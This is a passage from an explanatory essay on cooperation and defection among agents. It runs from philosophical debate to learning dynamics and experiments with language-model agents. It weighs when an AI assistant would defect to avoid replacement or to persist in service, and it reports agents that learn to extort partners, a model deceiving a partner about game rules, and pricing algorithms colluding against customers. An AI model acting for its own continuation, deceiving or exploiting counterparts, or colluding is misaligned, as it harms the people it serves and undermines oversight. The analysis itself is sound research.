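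Franssen's main objection is that the argument may apply only to a single rational agent that enters a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are choosing their dispositions too, *r* can no longer be taken as given. Suppose *p* is four times *q*. An agent then does best to become constrained if more than a fifth of the others are, and to stay straightforward if fewer are. A wholly constrained population can sustain itself, but so can a wholly straightforward one, and an agent can't work out from Gauthier's argument which of them it will be in. In a 2012 thesis on Gauthier's book, *Morals by Convention*, whether constraint is rational likewise depends partly on how many others already practise it.

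The economist Ken Binmore doubts that the recognition happens at all. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), he calls the idea that people can reliably signal how they will act the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy", and remarks that any newspaper contains countless accounts of successful deceit. He instead thinks people cooperate because they learn norms that suit the repeated games of ordinary life, where others punish defectors, and then apply those norms in situations where nobody can punish defection.

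One of Binmore's examples is a public goods experiment that the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran among the Orma of East Africa. Her research assistants immediately recognised the game as *harambee*, the local practice of collecting contributions for projects such as a school. Harambee penalises free-riders and the experiment did not, but Ensminger suggested that the game's familiarity may have prompted people's generosity. Binmore also cites two surveys of public goods experiments in which about 90% of participants ended up contributing nothing once they had practised against changing partners. If he is right, frequent cooperation between strangers is weak evidence that people are constrained maximisers.

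### Programs that read each other

It is harder for a program to deceive a partner that can read its code. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson used this fact to test Gauthier's idea by computer. He entered "moral robots" in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma and of Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. The moral robots did better than their amoral competitors.

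Such programs are hard to build. If one program must copy its partner's move and the partner must do the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both. Programs that run each other's code to predict each other's moves may also loop forever. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* argues that complete transparency of decision procedures is logically inconsistent, but it also offers a consistent model of partial transparency in which agents cooperate conditionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear what a program that literally followed Gauthier's rule would do against a copy of itself. Danielson built an approximation that cooperates with its copies, although it can't play against every possible program.

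He also built a less forgiving program, the reciprocal cooperator. It cooperates only with a partner that would cooperate if it did and defect if it didn't, so it exploits anyone who cooperates unconditionally. Each row of the table gives one program's score against each of the four, and its average if all four are equally common. The scores come from applying the encyclopedia's description of these programs to the standard payoffs.

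| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Constrained maximiser | Reciprocal cooperator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Constrained maximiser** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The reciprocal cooperator does best because it scores 5 points against the unconditional cooperator, while the constrained maximiser scores only 3. Danielson follows his chapter on reciprocal cooperation with one called "A Moral Monster?" But exploiting unconditional cooperators also protects cooperation. Unconditional cooperators can drift into a population of constrained maximisers, as they can among tit-for-tat agents, but among reciprocal cooperators they earn nothing and disappear.

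These results give a designer good reason to build agents that cooperate conditionally and visibly. But once its partner has committed to cooperating, an agent that is already running and can reconsider may have nothing to gain by keeping its side. The encyclopedia raises the same doubt about transparent players, who may not carry out an intention when they would benefit by ignoring it.

### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

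In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, a reply to Gauthier, the philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) accepts for the sake of argument that it is in our interests to be trustworthy. He denies that this makes it rational to keep a promise when we know that keeping it will be worse for us. His central argument is that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it.

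In one of his cases, two people on a desert island can see each other's dispositions. One of them becomes a person who always carries out his threats, and plans to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other can stay free only by becoming a person who ignores all threats, so she does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational for her to refuse and die, because she had good reason to become someone who ignores threats. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion.

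He later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. Parfit changes the case so that the disposition saved her life some time ago and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition did make her life go better, so on the revised view she should still refuse to hand over the coconut, even though she would soon be free if she did.

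Gauthier could avoid this result by asking whether the disposition benefits the agent at the moment it acts. But then he could no longer show that it is always rational to keep a promise. Being trustworthy benefits an agent while it is negotiating an agreement, but when it has to perform and can break the agreement quickly and in secret, it would be better off without the disposition. *Morals by Convention* raises a similar objection, that a constrained maximiser who has reached an agreement with another constrained maximiser does best to become a straightforward maximiser.

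Parfit's other main case comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees him take it and realizes that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational. Gauthier's view counts burning the manuscripts as rational too, even though it does nothing to drive the robber away, because it results from a disposition that was good for the man to have.

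Gauthier argued that anyone who accepts a policy as rational can't consistently reject the actions it requires. Parfit answers that the policy requires only the disposition, and that the harmful acts are unwelcome side effects. An agent's inability to change doesn't help Gauthier. A woman who can't bring herself to hand over the coconut may have an excuse, but that doesn't make her refusal rational. Similarly, one of Danielson's programs returns cooperation in its last exchange because its code allows nothing else, which shows only that its designer chose well.

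The same distinction between a disposition and an act applies to the argument from selection. Users who copy assistants that tend to defect are rewarding a disposition. That doesn't make each defection rational, just as the usefulness of constraint doesn't make each act of cooperation rational. For example, if users record scores in only some exchanges, an assistant can't improve its chances of staying by defecting in an exchange it knows they won't record. Premise 5 therefore has to be about what the particular act does for the agent.

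In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that a theory of rationality can leave everyone who follows it worse off without being refuted. He called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, each person achieves the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. The theory that each agent should do what is best for itself is self-defeating in this way in a single prisoner's dilemma, where agents who all follow it get 1 point each instead of 3. But the theory is meant to guide individuals, and each individual who follows it still does better than she would by cooperating, given what the others do. Parfit thought the charge of being self-defeating was more damaging to a morality, which everyone is meant to follow together.

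A group of generous assistants would have reason to take the charge seriously. If they all defect to keep their places, each pair produces 2 points a round instead of 6, and none improves its chance of being kept, because they all still score alike.

### Premise 5 for agents with different aims

An agent has no reason to defect to avoid being replaced if another agent would serve its aims just as well, and premise 5 doesn't apply to it. If it cares about outcomes and expects a worse successor, it has reason to defect only when limited defection secures a longer period to act on its aims.

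Premise 5 is sometimes true of an agent that wants points for itself. If its partner plays Grim and δ is 0.9, defecting becomes better only when cooperating adds more than about 13 percentage points to the agent's risk of removal in each round. The agent also does best to defect if its partner will defect anyway, or if this is the last round and nobody can see its disposition, but this follows from the dominance argument even without a threat of replacement.

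An agent that wants to persist for its own sake should do whatever keeps it in service. Cooperating may well do that if users keep the agents with the highest totals and most partners reciprocate, or if partners can see which agents are constrained maximisers and deal only with them.

Premise 5 is most secure for an agent that has to outscore a single rival. But such an agent gains nothing from mutual cooperation, so it isn't an example of an agent that defects despite knowing it would benefit from it.

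## What agents that learn by trial and error converge to

An agent can come to defect even if nobody replaces it and it never concludes that defection serves its aims. Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program after each attempt so that actions followed by higher rewards become more likely. If the rewards are the agent's own points, training can gradually make it less cooperative, much as selection does to a population.

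### Selection among one agent's actions

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability *p*, and rescale the payoffs to run from 0 to 1. After each round, the agent raises the probability of the action it just took. It closes a fraction of the gap between that probability and 1, equal to the payoff multiplied by a step size α. If it cooperated and got *u*, *p* rises by α*u*(1 − *p*). If it defected and got *v*, *p* falls by α*vp*. It cooperates with probability *p* and defects otherwise, so on average *p* changes by

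*p* · α*u*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*) · α*vp* = α*p*(1 − *p*)(*u* − *v*),

where *u* and *v* now stand for average payoffs. This is the replicator equation for two strategies, with the agent's probability of cooperating in place of the share of cooperators. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a learning model of this type, which the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller had proposed in the 1950s, converges to the replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit.

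When two agents both cooperate, the 3 points each earns reinforce cooperation, but cooperation still declines because defection is reinforced more. If both agents cooperate 90% of the time, defecting earns an average of 1.9 points more than cooperating, so with a step size of 0.1 each agent's probability of cooperating, *p*, falls by about 0.003 a round.

The limit assumes tiny steps, and chance affects the outcome more when steps are larger. With a step size of 1, each round of mutual cooperation closes 60% of the gap between *p* and 1. If two agents both start with *p* at 90%, the chance that neither ever defects is then about 71%, compared with 3% at a step size of 0.1. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, found that models with the same replicator limit can behave very differently in discrete time, even in simple games with two players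 and two actions.

### The slope towards defection

Many current methods estimate how the expected reward would change if the agent altered its behaviour slightly, and then move it in the direction that raises the reward. In the single-round dilemma, an agent that cooperates with probability *p* against a partner that cooperates with probability *q* expects

3*pq* + 5(1 − *p*)*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

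The learner's expected payoff changes at the rate 3*q* − 5*q* − (1 − *q*), or −1 − *q*, as its probability of cooperating, *p*, rises, where *q* is the partner's probability of cooperating. The rate is negative for every *q*, so a learner that treats its partner as fixed always drifts towards defection. The incentive to defect is strongest when the partner always cooperates.

The same agent would gain at the rate 4 − *p* if its partner cooperated more. If both started at the same level of cooperation *x* and raised it together, each would gain at the rate 3 − 2*x*, which is always positive. A learner that counts only the effect of its own moves ignores these gains, which is correct in a single round against an independent partner.

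In a repeated game, it can be a mistake. Suppose a game is so long that the opening round hardly matters. One agent, the reciprocator, repays its partner's cooperation in the next round with probability *r* and always answers a defection with a defection. The partner cooperates with probability *q* in every round. Their average payoffs per round are:

- 1 + 4*q* − *rq* − *rq*² for the reciprocator
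- 1 + 4*rq* − *q* − *rq*² for the partner

The reciprocator's payoff changes with *r* at the rate −*q*(1 + *q*). If it treats *q* as fixed, it learns to stop repaying cooperation, because repaying loses it points and its calculation includes no benefit from doing so. The partner's payoff changes with *q* at the rate 4*r* − 1 − 2*rq*. When *q* is 0.2, for example, the partner learns to cooperate more only if *r* is above about 0.28. As *r* falls, that incentive disappears, and the pair ends in mutual defection.

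*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) was an early study of learning agents in the repeated game, and later researchers cite it for the finding that independent learners tend to defect. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) confirmed this for learners that follow the exact gradient of their own reward. In its version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. The learners averaged −1.98 over 50 training runs. They ended up playing best replies to each other, but their training against each other had removed the reciprocity that would have made cooperation a best reply.

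### Anticipating the other's learning

Foerster and colleagues proposed a learner that takes into account how its own behaviour will affect its partner's next learning step. They called the method LOLA. Instead of the plain slope of its own payoff, the reciprocator would follow

∂*V*₁/∂*r* + η · (∂*V*₁/∂*q*) · (∂²*V*₂/∂*r*∂*q*),

where *V*₁ is its own payoff, *V*₂ is its partner's, and η is the partner's step size. Suppose *r* and *q* both start at 0.2 and both agents use a step size of 0.1. One update then goes as follows.

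1. The reciprocator finds the slope of its own payoff, −0.24. By itself, this would lower *r* to 0.176.
2. It predicts its partner's next step. The partner's slope is −0.28, so *q* is about to fall by 0.028.
3. It works out how *r* affects that step. The partner's slope rises by 3.6 per unit of *r*, so the step rises by 0.36.
4. It multiplies this by the value to itself of more cooperation from its partner, 3.72 per unit of *q*, and gets 1.34.
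5. It adds the two parts, −0.24 and 1.34, and gets 1.10. With a step size of 0.1, *r* rises from 0.2 to 0.31.

At *r* = 0.31 the partner's slope is about +0.12, so the partner now learns to cooperate more, even though it still treats the reciprocator as fixed. If the partner learned much more slowly, with η below about 0.018, the correction would be too small to outweigh the −0.24. A learner that looks only one step ahead can therefore miss the benefit of shaping a slow partner.

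Anticipation doesn't help in the single-round game, because the more an agent cooperates, the more its partner gains by defecting. The correction therefore pushes the agent further towards defection. The method needs strategies that respond to the partner's earlier moves, which requires memory.

When both agents used LOLA in the repeated game, they averaged −1.06, and 81% played tit for tat. Foerster and colleagues also paired the two kinds of learner with each other. The table gives the average payoff per round for the learner in each row.

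| | Partner treats it as fixed | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Treats partner as fixed** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **Uses LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA scores higher against either partner, so a developer who cares only about its own agent's score has reason to adopt it. Both developers do best when both adopt it. A more elaborate learner that assumed its partner was using LOLA scored −1.17 against LOLA, worse than the −1.04 that plain LOLA scored.

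These agents could read their partner's parameters, which a competitor would rarely allow. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to infer their partner's policy from its moves. They used a grid game in which an agent gets a point for any coin it takes, but its partner loses two points if the coin is the partner's colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour when they could read their partner's parameters, and about 60% when they had to infer its policy. Ordinary learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately.

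### Shaping a partner in order to exploit it

A learner that can teach its partner to cooperate can also teach it to accept bad terms. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents that observe several games in a row and so can see their partners learning. Against ordinary learners, these agents learned the kind of extortion that Press and Dyson described. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both ended up cooperating.

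Training pools that mixed ordinary and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, but pools of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection because no agent in them visibly learned between games. In the mixed pools, ordinary learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to switch from constant defection to extortion, and meeting other extortioners gave them a reason to move from extortion to cooperation.

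This also helps explain LOLA, which assumes its partner is an ordinary learner even when the partner uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant". According to Meulemans and colleagues, LOLA still works when it looks only a few steps ahead, because the partner it simulates resembles the real partner, who resists extortion. When LOLA looks many steps ahead, the simulated partner becomes easy to extort. The agents then try to extort each other, and both earn little.

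In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one agent to exploit another, using Google's two-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2. Two ordinary learners converged to mutual defection, which earned each of them 1 point a round. The researchers then replaced one learner with a shaper, which updated itself only after watching its partner learn through five games of 20 rounds. After training, the shaper averaged 3.96 points a round and its partner 0.10. The partner kept cooperating even though always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1 point a round.

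In a variant, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. The shaper then led its partner to cooperate, and the partner averaged 2.86. Shaping can therefore help or harm a partner that only follows its own rewards, depending on how the shaper is rewarded.

### Language models that start out cooperative

Language models start these games with some inclination to cooperate, but training them to maximise their own rewards can remove it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained open models from several families this way, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions relabelled A and B, every model's payoff started above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell to it.

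A second game required communication. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to take. Over many rounds, both do best if they report their hands truthfully and let the player who values the coins more take them all. The trained models reported their hands honestly, so they had the information they needed to cooperate. Each still demanded all the coins, because training had rewarded them for grabbing.

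Piche and colleagues then adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that needs less computation than LOLA. It reinforces actions that benefit the partner if the agent's own recent results were better than expected, and discourages them if its results were worse. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters averaged 2.96 points in the repeated dilemma with the method and 1.0 without it. In the coin game, the model averaged about 41 with the method and 29 without it, compared with about 50 for models trained to maximise the two players' joint reward.

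The new agents were also harder for other models to learn to exploit. A model trained against a fixed copy of a new agent learned to cooperate with it, while a model trained against OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it, sometimes by misstating which hand beats which.

This is good evidence that the training rule, and not only the model's initial inclinations, helps determine how a model ends up behaving. It is weaker evidence that Advantage Alignment is a dependable remedy, because two of its eight training runs still ended in greedy play and all three attempts to transfer it to another model, Olmo 3, failed. Training also needs information about the other agent's rewards, which rival companies may be unwilling to share.

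### Training against varied partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents can learn to cooperate without calculating how their partners learn. They trained small neural networks on games of 100 rounds. Half of each agent's games were against another learner, and half were against fixed strategies that responded only to the previous round, with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agents had to work out from the moves alone what kind of opponent they faced.

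Weis and colleagues trained agents against a mix of fixed strategies and other learners. The learners came to cooperate with each other under both training methods the researchers tried. They ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the fixed strategies. They also did so when the researchers kept the mix but told each agent at the start which fixed strategy it faced, or that it faced another learner.

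So here, knowing more about a partner made cooperation less likely. Weis and colleagues argue that an agent that doesn't know its partner must learn to adapt during the game, which lets the partner influence it, first by extortion. When both agents can do this to each other, the mutual pressure leads them to cooperate, as in the experiments by Meulemans and colleagues. An agent that already knows its partner doesn't need to learn to adapt in this way.

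The stages of the experiment support this account. An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to find a good response to its opponent within a game. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of that first agent learned to extort it. When two of these extortioners were trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation, although with one of the two training methods some pairs later returned to defecting.

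It is unclear how far the result extends, because the game has a fixed length of 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues treat it as an approximation to an endless game, since their small networks don't exploit the ending. More capable learners might discover that defecting in the last round scores higher, and then start defecting in progressively earlier rounds.

### When simple learners cooperate

Some learners sustain cooperation even though they treat their partners as part of a fixed environment. The best-known cases use Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table that estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation, with later rewards counting for less. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by trying another. It then moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the situation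 it reached.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learners set prices for competing firms in simulated markets. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it for a while and then gradually returned to high prices. This held when firms had different costs or faced different demand, and when the number of firms changed.

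Firms cannot always tell whether a rival cheated. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues found in a follow-up, *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, that Q-learners can still collude in this case if given enough time. Low prices set off price wars that are harsh at first and then fade, whether a rival cut its price or demand fell.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Q-learners which remember one round can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift. With the standard payoffs this strategy cannot be stable for them, because a discount factor below 1 is never enough to deter a single defection. If defecting on a cooperator pays 4 instead of 5, any discount factor above 0.5 is enough. Take 0.6, and suppose two copies that share one table start with these estimates:

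| Previous round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Both defected** | 4 | 5 |
| **Both cooperated** | 6 | 7 |

At first both agents always defect. Steady defection is worth only 2.5 (1 point a round, discounted), so their estimate for defecting after mutual defection gradually falls from 5. Once it drops below 4, their estimate for cooperating after mutual defection, both switch to cooperating there. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Defecting after mutual cooperation is then worth about 4.4, so the estimate for it falls too, from 7. Once it drops below 6, their estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation, both keep cooperating, and the estimate for cooperating rises towards 7.5, the true value of steady cooperation.

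This works only if the initial estimates are optimistic. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection had started at 2, the agents would have kept defecting. The proof also relies on the shared table, which makes both agents start cooperating in the same round. An agent that tried it alone would get 0. In effect, the agents move together to an outcome where both gain, which a learner that follows the slope −1 − *q* never finds. Bertrand and colleagues cite experiments in which agents with separate tables still cooperated most of the time, but their theorem doesn't cover that case.

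Exploration can prevent agents from learning to cooperate. In simulations by Bertrand and colleagues, no pair learned to cooperate when each agent chose its less favoured action 20% of the time, because frequent random defections make win-stay, lose-shift unstable. Lower learning rates made cooperation more likely in these simulations, but under the simple reinforcement rule above, higher rates gave two mostly cooperative agents a better chance of settling into lasting cooperation. The effect of the learning rate therefore depends on the learning rule and on where the agents start.

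Algorithms may set high prices because they failed to learn how to compete or because they punish price cuts, which requires memory. Bertrand and colleagues report earlier results showing that Q-learners with no memory always have an equilibrium in defection and never one where cooperation has the higher estimated value. Such learners may still cooperate part of the time, but they can't remember that a rival undercut them and so can't punish it. Their high prices would therefore be a failure to learn how to compete. The algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied do punish price cuts, so each has reason to keep its price high.

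### Who pays for the cooperation

When two sellers cooperate by keeping their prices high, their customers pay more. Bertrand and colleagues point out that economists regard this kind of cooperation as harmful and often illegal, while researchers in reinforcement learning usually treat cooperation as the goal.

A study of German petrol stations, where pricing software based on machine learning spread after 2017, found that profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted it. That fits the idea that the programs learned not to compete with one another, though we can't tell from margins alone what strategy the software had learned. If it did learn to collude, drivers would have been better off with programs that defected.

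## Experiments that put language-model agents under selection

Selection in the experiments below changes how many agents use each language model or instruction but, unlike training, doesn't change the models themselves. This is a fair test of premise 4, that defectors spread regardless of what the agents understand, because the models have good knowledge of the prisoner's dilemma. The results so far conflict. Aggressive strategies have mostly become less common in games between two agents, while selfish ones have largely become dominant in games among 64 agents.

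### Twelve agents playing in pairs

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing each move as they played. Earlier work had found that models choosing move by move can fail to detect even an opponent that mirrors them. For each prompt style, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. ChatGPT-4o then turned all of them into code.

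Each agent in the simulation had one of these three attitudes, and for every match it drew one of that attitude's 25 strategies at random. All twelve agents played one another, and each agent's fitness was its total payoff. A Moran process without mutation then copied attitudes from agent to agent until all twelve had the same one. If attitude made no difference to payoffs, aggression would take over in a third of runs when it started with four of the twelve agents, and in two-thirds when it started with eight.

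Aggression did worse than that, taking over in 4 to 19% of runs from a balanced start, depending on the model and prompt, and in 35 to 66% when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive. The 66% came from ChatGPT-4o with a direct prompt. Its aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 points a round against cooperative ones, which got 1.55, but cooperative strategies earned 3.00 from each other. With eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral, an aggressive agent and a cooperative one both average 1.94 points. Selection therefore favours neither, and aggression wins about as often as expected from its two-thirds share of the starting population.

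Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6) and ran each condition 500 times. Each model wrote strategies under three kinds of prompt. One described the game directly, another disguised it as something like a trade negotiation, and the third had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt. In half of the conditions, every move had a 10% chance of flipping by accident. The table gives the share of runs that ended with twelve aggressive agents, averaged over the twelve combinations of model and prompt, with the range in brackets.

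| Aggressive agents at the start | Expected by luck | Without errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 of 12** | 33% | 13% (2–27%) | 29% (14–40%) |
| **8 of 12** | 67% | 42% (12–65%) | 65% (52–77%) |

From a balanced start without errors, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations. In one of the two exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's neutral agents finished ahead of its cooperative agents by 4 runs in 500. How often aggression takes over is a better measure of what selection did than how often the cooperative attitude won, because the neutral strategies cooperated almost as much as the cooperative ones.

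The 52 to 77% in the last cell averages slightly below what luck alone would produce, so it doesn't show a general advantage for aggression. Only three combinations, all with Gemini models, ended above 67%. Errors seem mainly to weaken selection. About one round in five contains at least one accidental move, so an agent can't tell whether its partner meant to exploit it. Willis and colleagues suggest that this makes agents slower to retaliate, which lets restrained aggression go unpunished. Errors also make cooperation less valuable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned 2.99 points from each other without errors and 2.07 with them. When that model had criticised its own strategies, errors left cooperative agents only 0.03 points ahead of aggressive ones against every kind of opponent. Aggression then took over in 37% of runs from a balanced start, close to the third expected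 by luck.

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, and used a single outside model to write the code for all the strategies. Aggressive agents took over in 1 to 23% of balanced runs without errors. When another model recoded a tenth of the strategies, these figures moved by at most 4 percentage points, but the cooperative attitude won most often in 9 of 12 combinations, up from 6. So the choice of coding model has little effect on the low rate of aggressive takeovers, but it does affect whether cooperative or neutral agents win.

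### What self-critique did to aggressive strategies

In both of the first two studies, aggressive strategies cooperated more, and so earned more, after the model had criticised and rewritten them. When two of Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive agents played each other, each earned 1.00 point a round with a direct prompt, the payoff of constant mutual defection, and 2.43 after self-critique. The gap between the cooperation rates of its cooperative and aggressive agents shrank from 56 percentage points to 16.

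Aggression spread more easily with better payoffs. It took over in 23% of runs that started balanced, up from 2%, and in 59% of runs that started with an aggressive majority, up from 12%. Willis and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous because a user who asks a model to improve its strategy may unintentionally make aggression more viable.

But a takeover by the rewritten strategies does much less damage, because a population that averages 2.43 points is mostly cooperating. If every other outcome is worth about 3 points, self-critique raises this model's average loss to aggressive takeovers from 0.04 to 0.13 points a round when the start is balanced, and from 0.24 to 0.34 when aggressive strategies start with a majority. These increases are smaller than one would expect from the takeover rates alone.

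With ChatGPT-4o, self-critique even made an aggressive majority less secure. Before self-critique, an aggressive agent earned more against an aggressive opponent (1.81 points) than a cooperative agent did (1.55), so a large enough aggressive majority could sustain itself. After self-critique, the cooperative agent earned more (2.53 points versus 2.20), and aggressive agents that started in the majority took over 49% of the time, down from 66%.

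### Five hundred users copying one another

The 512-user simulation behind the rate-limited service example gave much worse results. In it, Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each write 512 selfish and 512 collective-minded strategies per game. A user who switched to another user's set-up drew a new strategy from the matching set instead of copying that user's strategy. The agents played 20 rounds in groups of 4 or 64, and after each round they saw how many others had cooperated but not which ones.

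Besides the public goods game, the agents played two others. In the threshold game, each contributor gives up one unit, and everyone gets two units if at least half the group contributes. In the resource game, players harvest a resource that grows back, such as a forest, and each can take a modest share or twice as much. The table shows the state of the populations after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is scaled so that 0% is the lowest total payoff a group can get and 100% is the highest.

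| | Collective-minded, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective-minded, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| **Threshold** | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| **Resource** | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The 23% in the threshold game is no better than universal defection, since a group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores 24%. The worst outcome in that game is to fall one contributor short, because nearly half the group then contributes without any benefit.

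Without selection, random mutation would keep the collective-minded share at about half. Even in groups of four, selection pushed the share below that level in the public goods and threshold games, and only slightly above it in the resource game. When Willis and colleagues strengthened selection by making copying four times as sensitive to payoffs, the collective-minded share in groups of four fell from 40% to 18% in the public goods game and from 56% to 12% in the resource game.

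Yet welfare in the resource game rose to 94%. Gemini's selfish strategies had taken over 87% of the population, but in small groups they harvest with enough restraint to keep the resource going. A selfish instruction can therefore spread without spreading defection. In groups of 64, this restraint did not survive, and the same increase in selection strength reduced welfare from 15% to 8%.

### Why reciprocity fails in large groups

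In the public goods game, a contributor loses a net half unit in a group of four and almost a whole unit in a group of 64. The simulation rescales payoffs by the range that the game allows, which makes the losses closer, at 25% of the range in the small group and 33% in the large one. In either case, selection would reduce agents that always contribute to 2% of the population or less, and only mutation would keep them there. Since 40% of users in groups of four were still using the collective instruction, the strategies it produced must have withheld contributions from groups that didn't reciprocate.

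Suppose some agents are reciprocators, which contribute in the first round and afterwards only if everyone else contributed in the round before. The rest never contribute. By contributing in the first round, a reciprocator loses 1 − 2/*n* units in a group of *n*. If all the others are reciprocators too, it then gets two units instead of one in each of the 19 remaining rounds. If *x* is the share of reciprocators in the population, the chance of landing in such a group is *x*ⁿ⁻¹, so they earn more than free-riders when

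19*x*ⁿ⁻¹ > 1 − 2/*n*.

Reciprocators therefore need to make up about 30% of the population in groups of four and 95% in groups of 64. Longer games lower this threshold far more for small groups than for large ones. With 1,000 rounds, it is 8% in groups of four and 90% in groups of 64.

The main obstacle for reciprocators in the group of 64 is that a single free-rider ends the cooperation of the 63 others. The share each agent gets back from its own contribution matters less. If the pot were multiplied by 32, each contributor would get back half a unit, just as in the group of four, and full cooperation would be worth 32 units a round, but reciprocators would still need to be 89% of the population.

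If contributors are more tolerant, the free-rider benefits. When 63 contributors tolerate one member who never contributes, that member collects about 59 units over 20 rounds, while each contributor gets 39. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed this problem in a 1988 paper on reciprocity in sizable groups and concluded that the conditions under which reciprocity can evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow. The problem doesn't arise between two players, because withholding cooperation hurts only the player who defected.

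The models' strategies illustrate both difficulties. Claude's most typical collective-minded strategy for the public goods game always contributes if at least half of the others contributed in the previous round. It still contributes a quarter of the time when almost nobody did, so free-riders in a large group can keep benefiting from its contributions. GPT-5.4 Mini's most typical selfish strategy keeps its unit in the first round, and withholds it permanently after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the others contributed. If everyone in a group plays this strategy, nobody contributes in the first two rounds, so nobody ever contributes.

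Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. If half the population is collective-minded, about 6% of groups of four will consist entirely of collective-minded agents by chance, and these groups do very well. This practically never happens in groups of 64. But the lucky groups help only if their members stop contributing when they are placed with free-riders in other games, because agents that always contribute earn on average half a unit a round less than free-riders, however the groups turn out. Luck in itself also seems to matter little, since quadrupling the number of games per generation, which evens out luck, left the results almost unchanged.

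The threshold game is difficult even with four players. A contribution changes the outcome only if exactly one of the other three players contributes. If they contribute independently and with equal probability, this happens at most 44% of the time, so the expected return on contributing one unit is at most 0.89 units. In a group of 64, the chance is about 10% and the expected return is about 0.2 units. Willis and colleagues add that collective-minded strategies contribute more often than the threshold requires. Where these strategies are common, a selfish agent can therefore free-ride without endangering the benefit, and selfishness spreads.

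### Whether group size explains the disagreement

Zúñiga Bolívar noticed that these results conflict with the cooperative outcomes in pairs, but did not settle whether the cause was the way agents copy one another or the size of the population. The published payoffs allow a partial answer.

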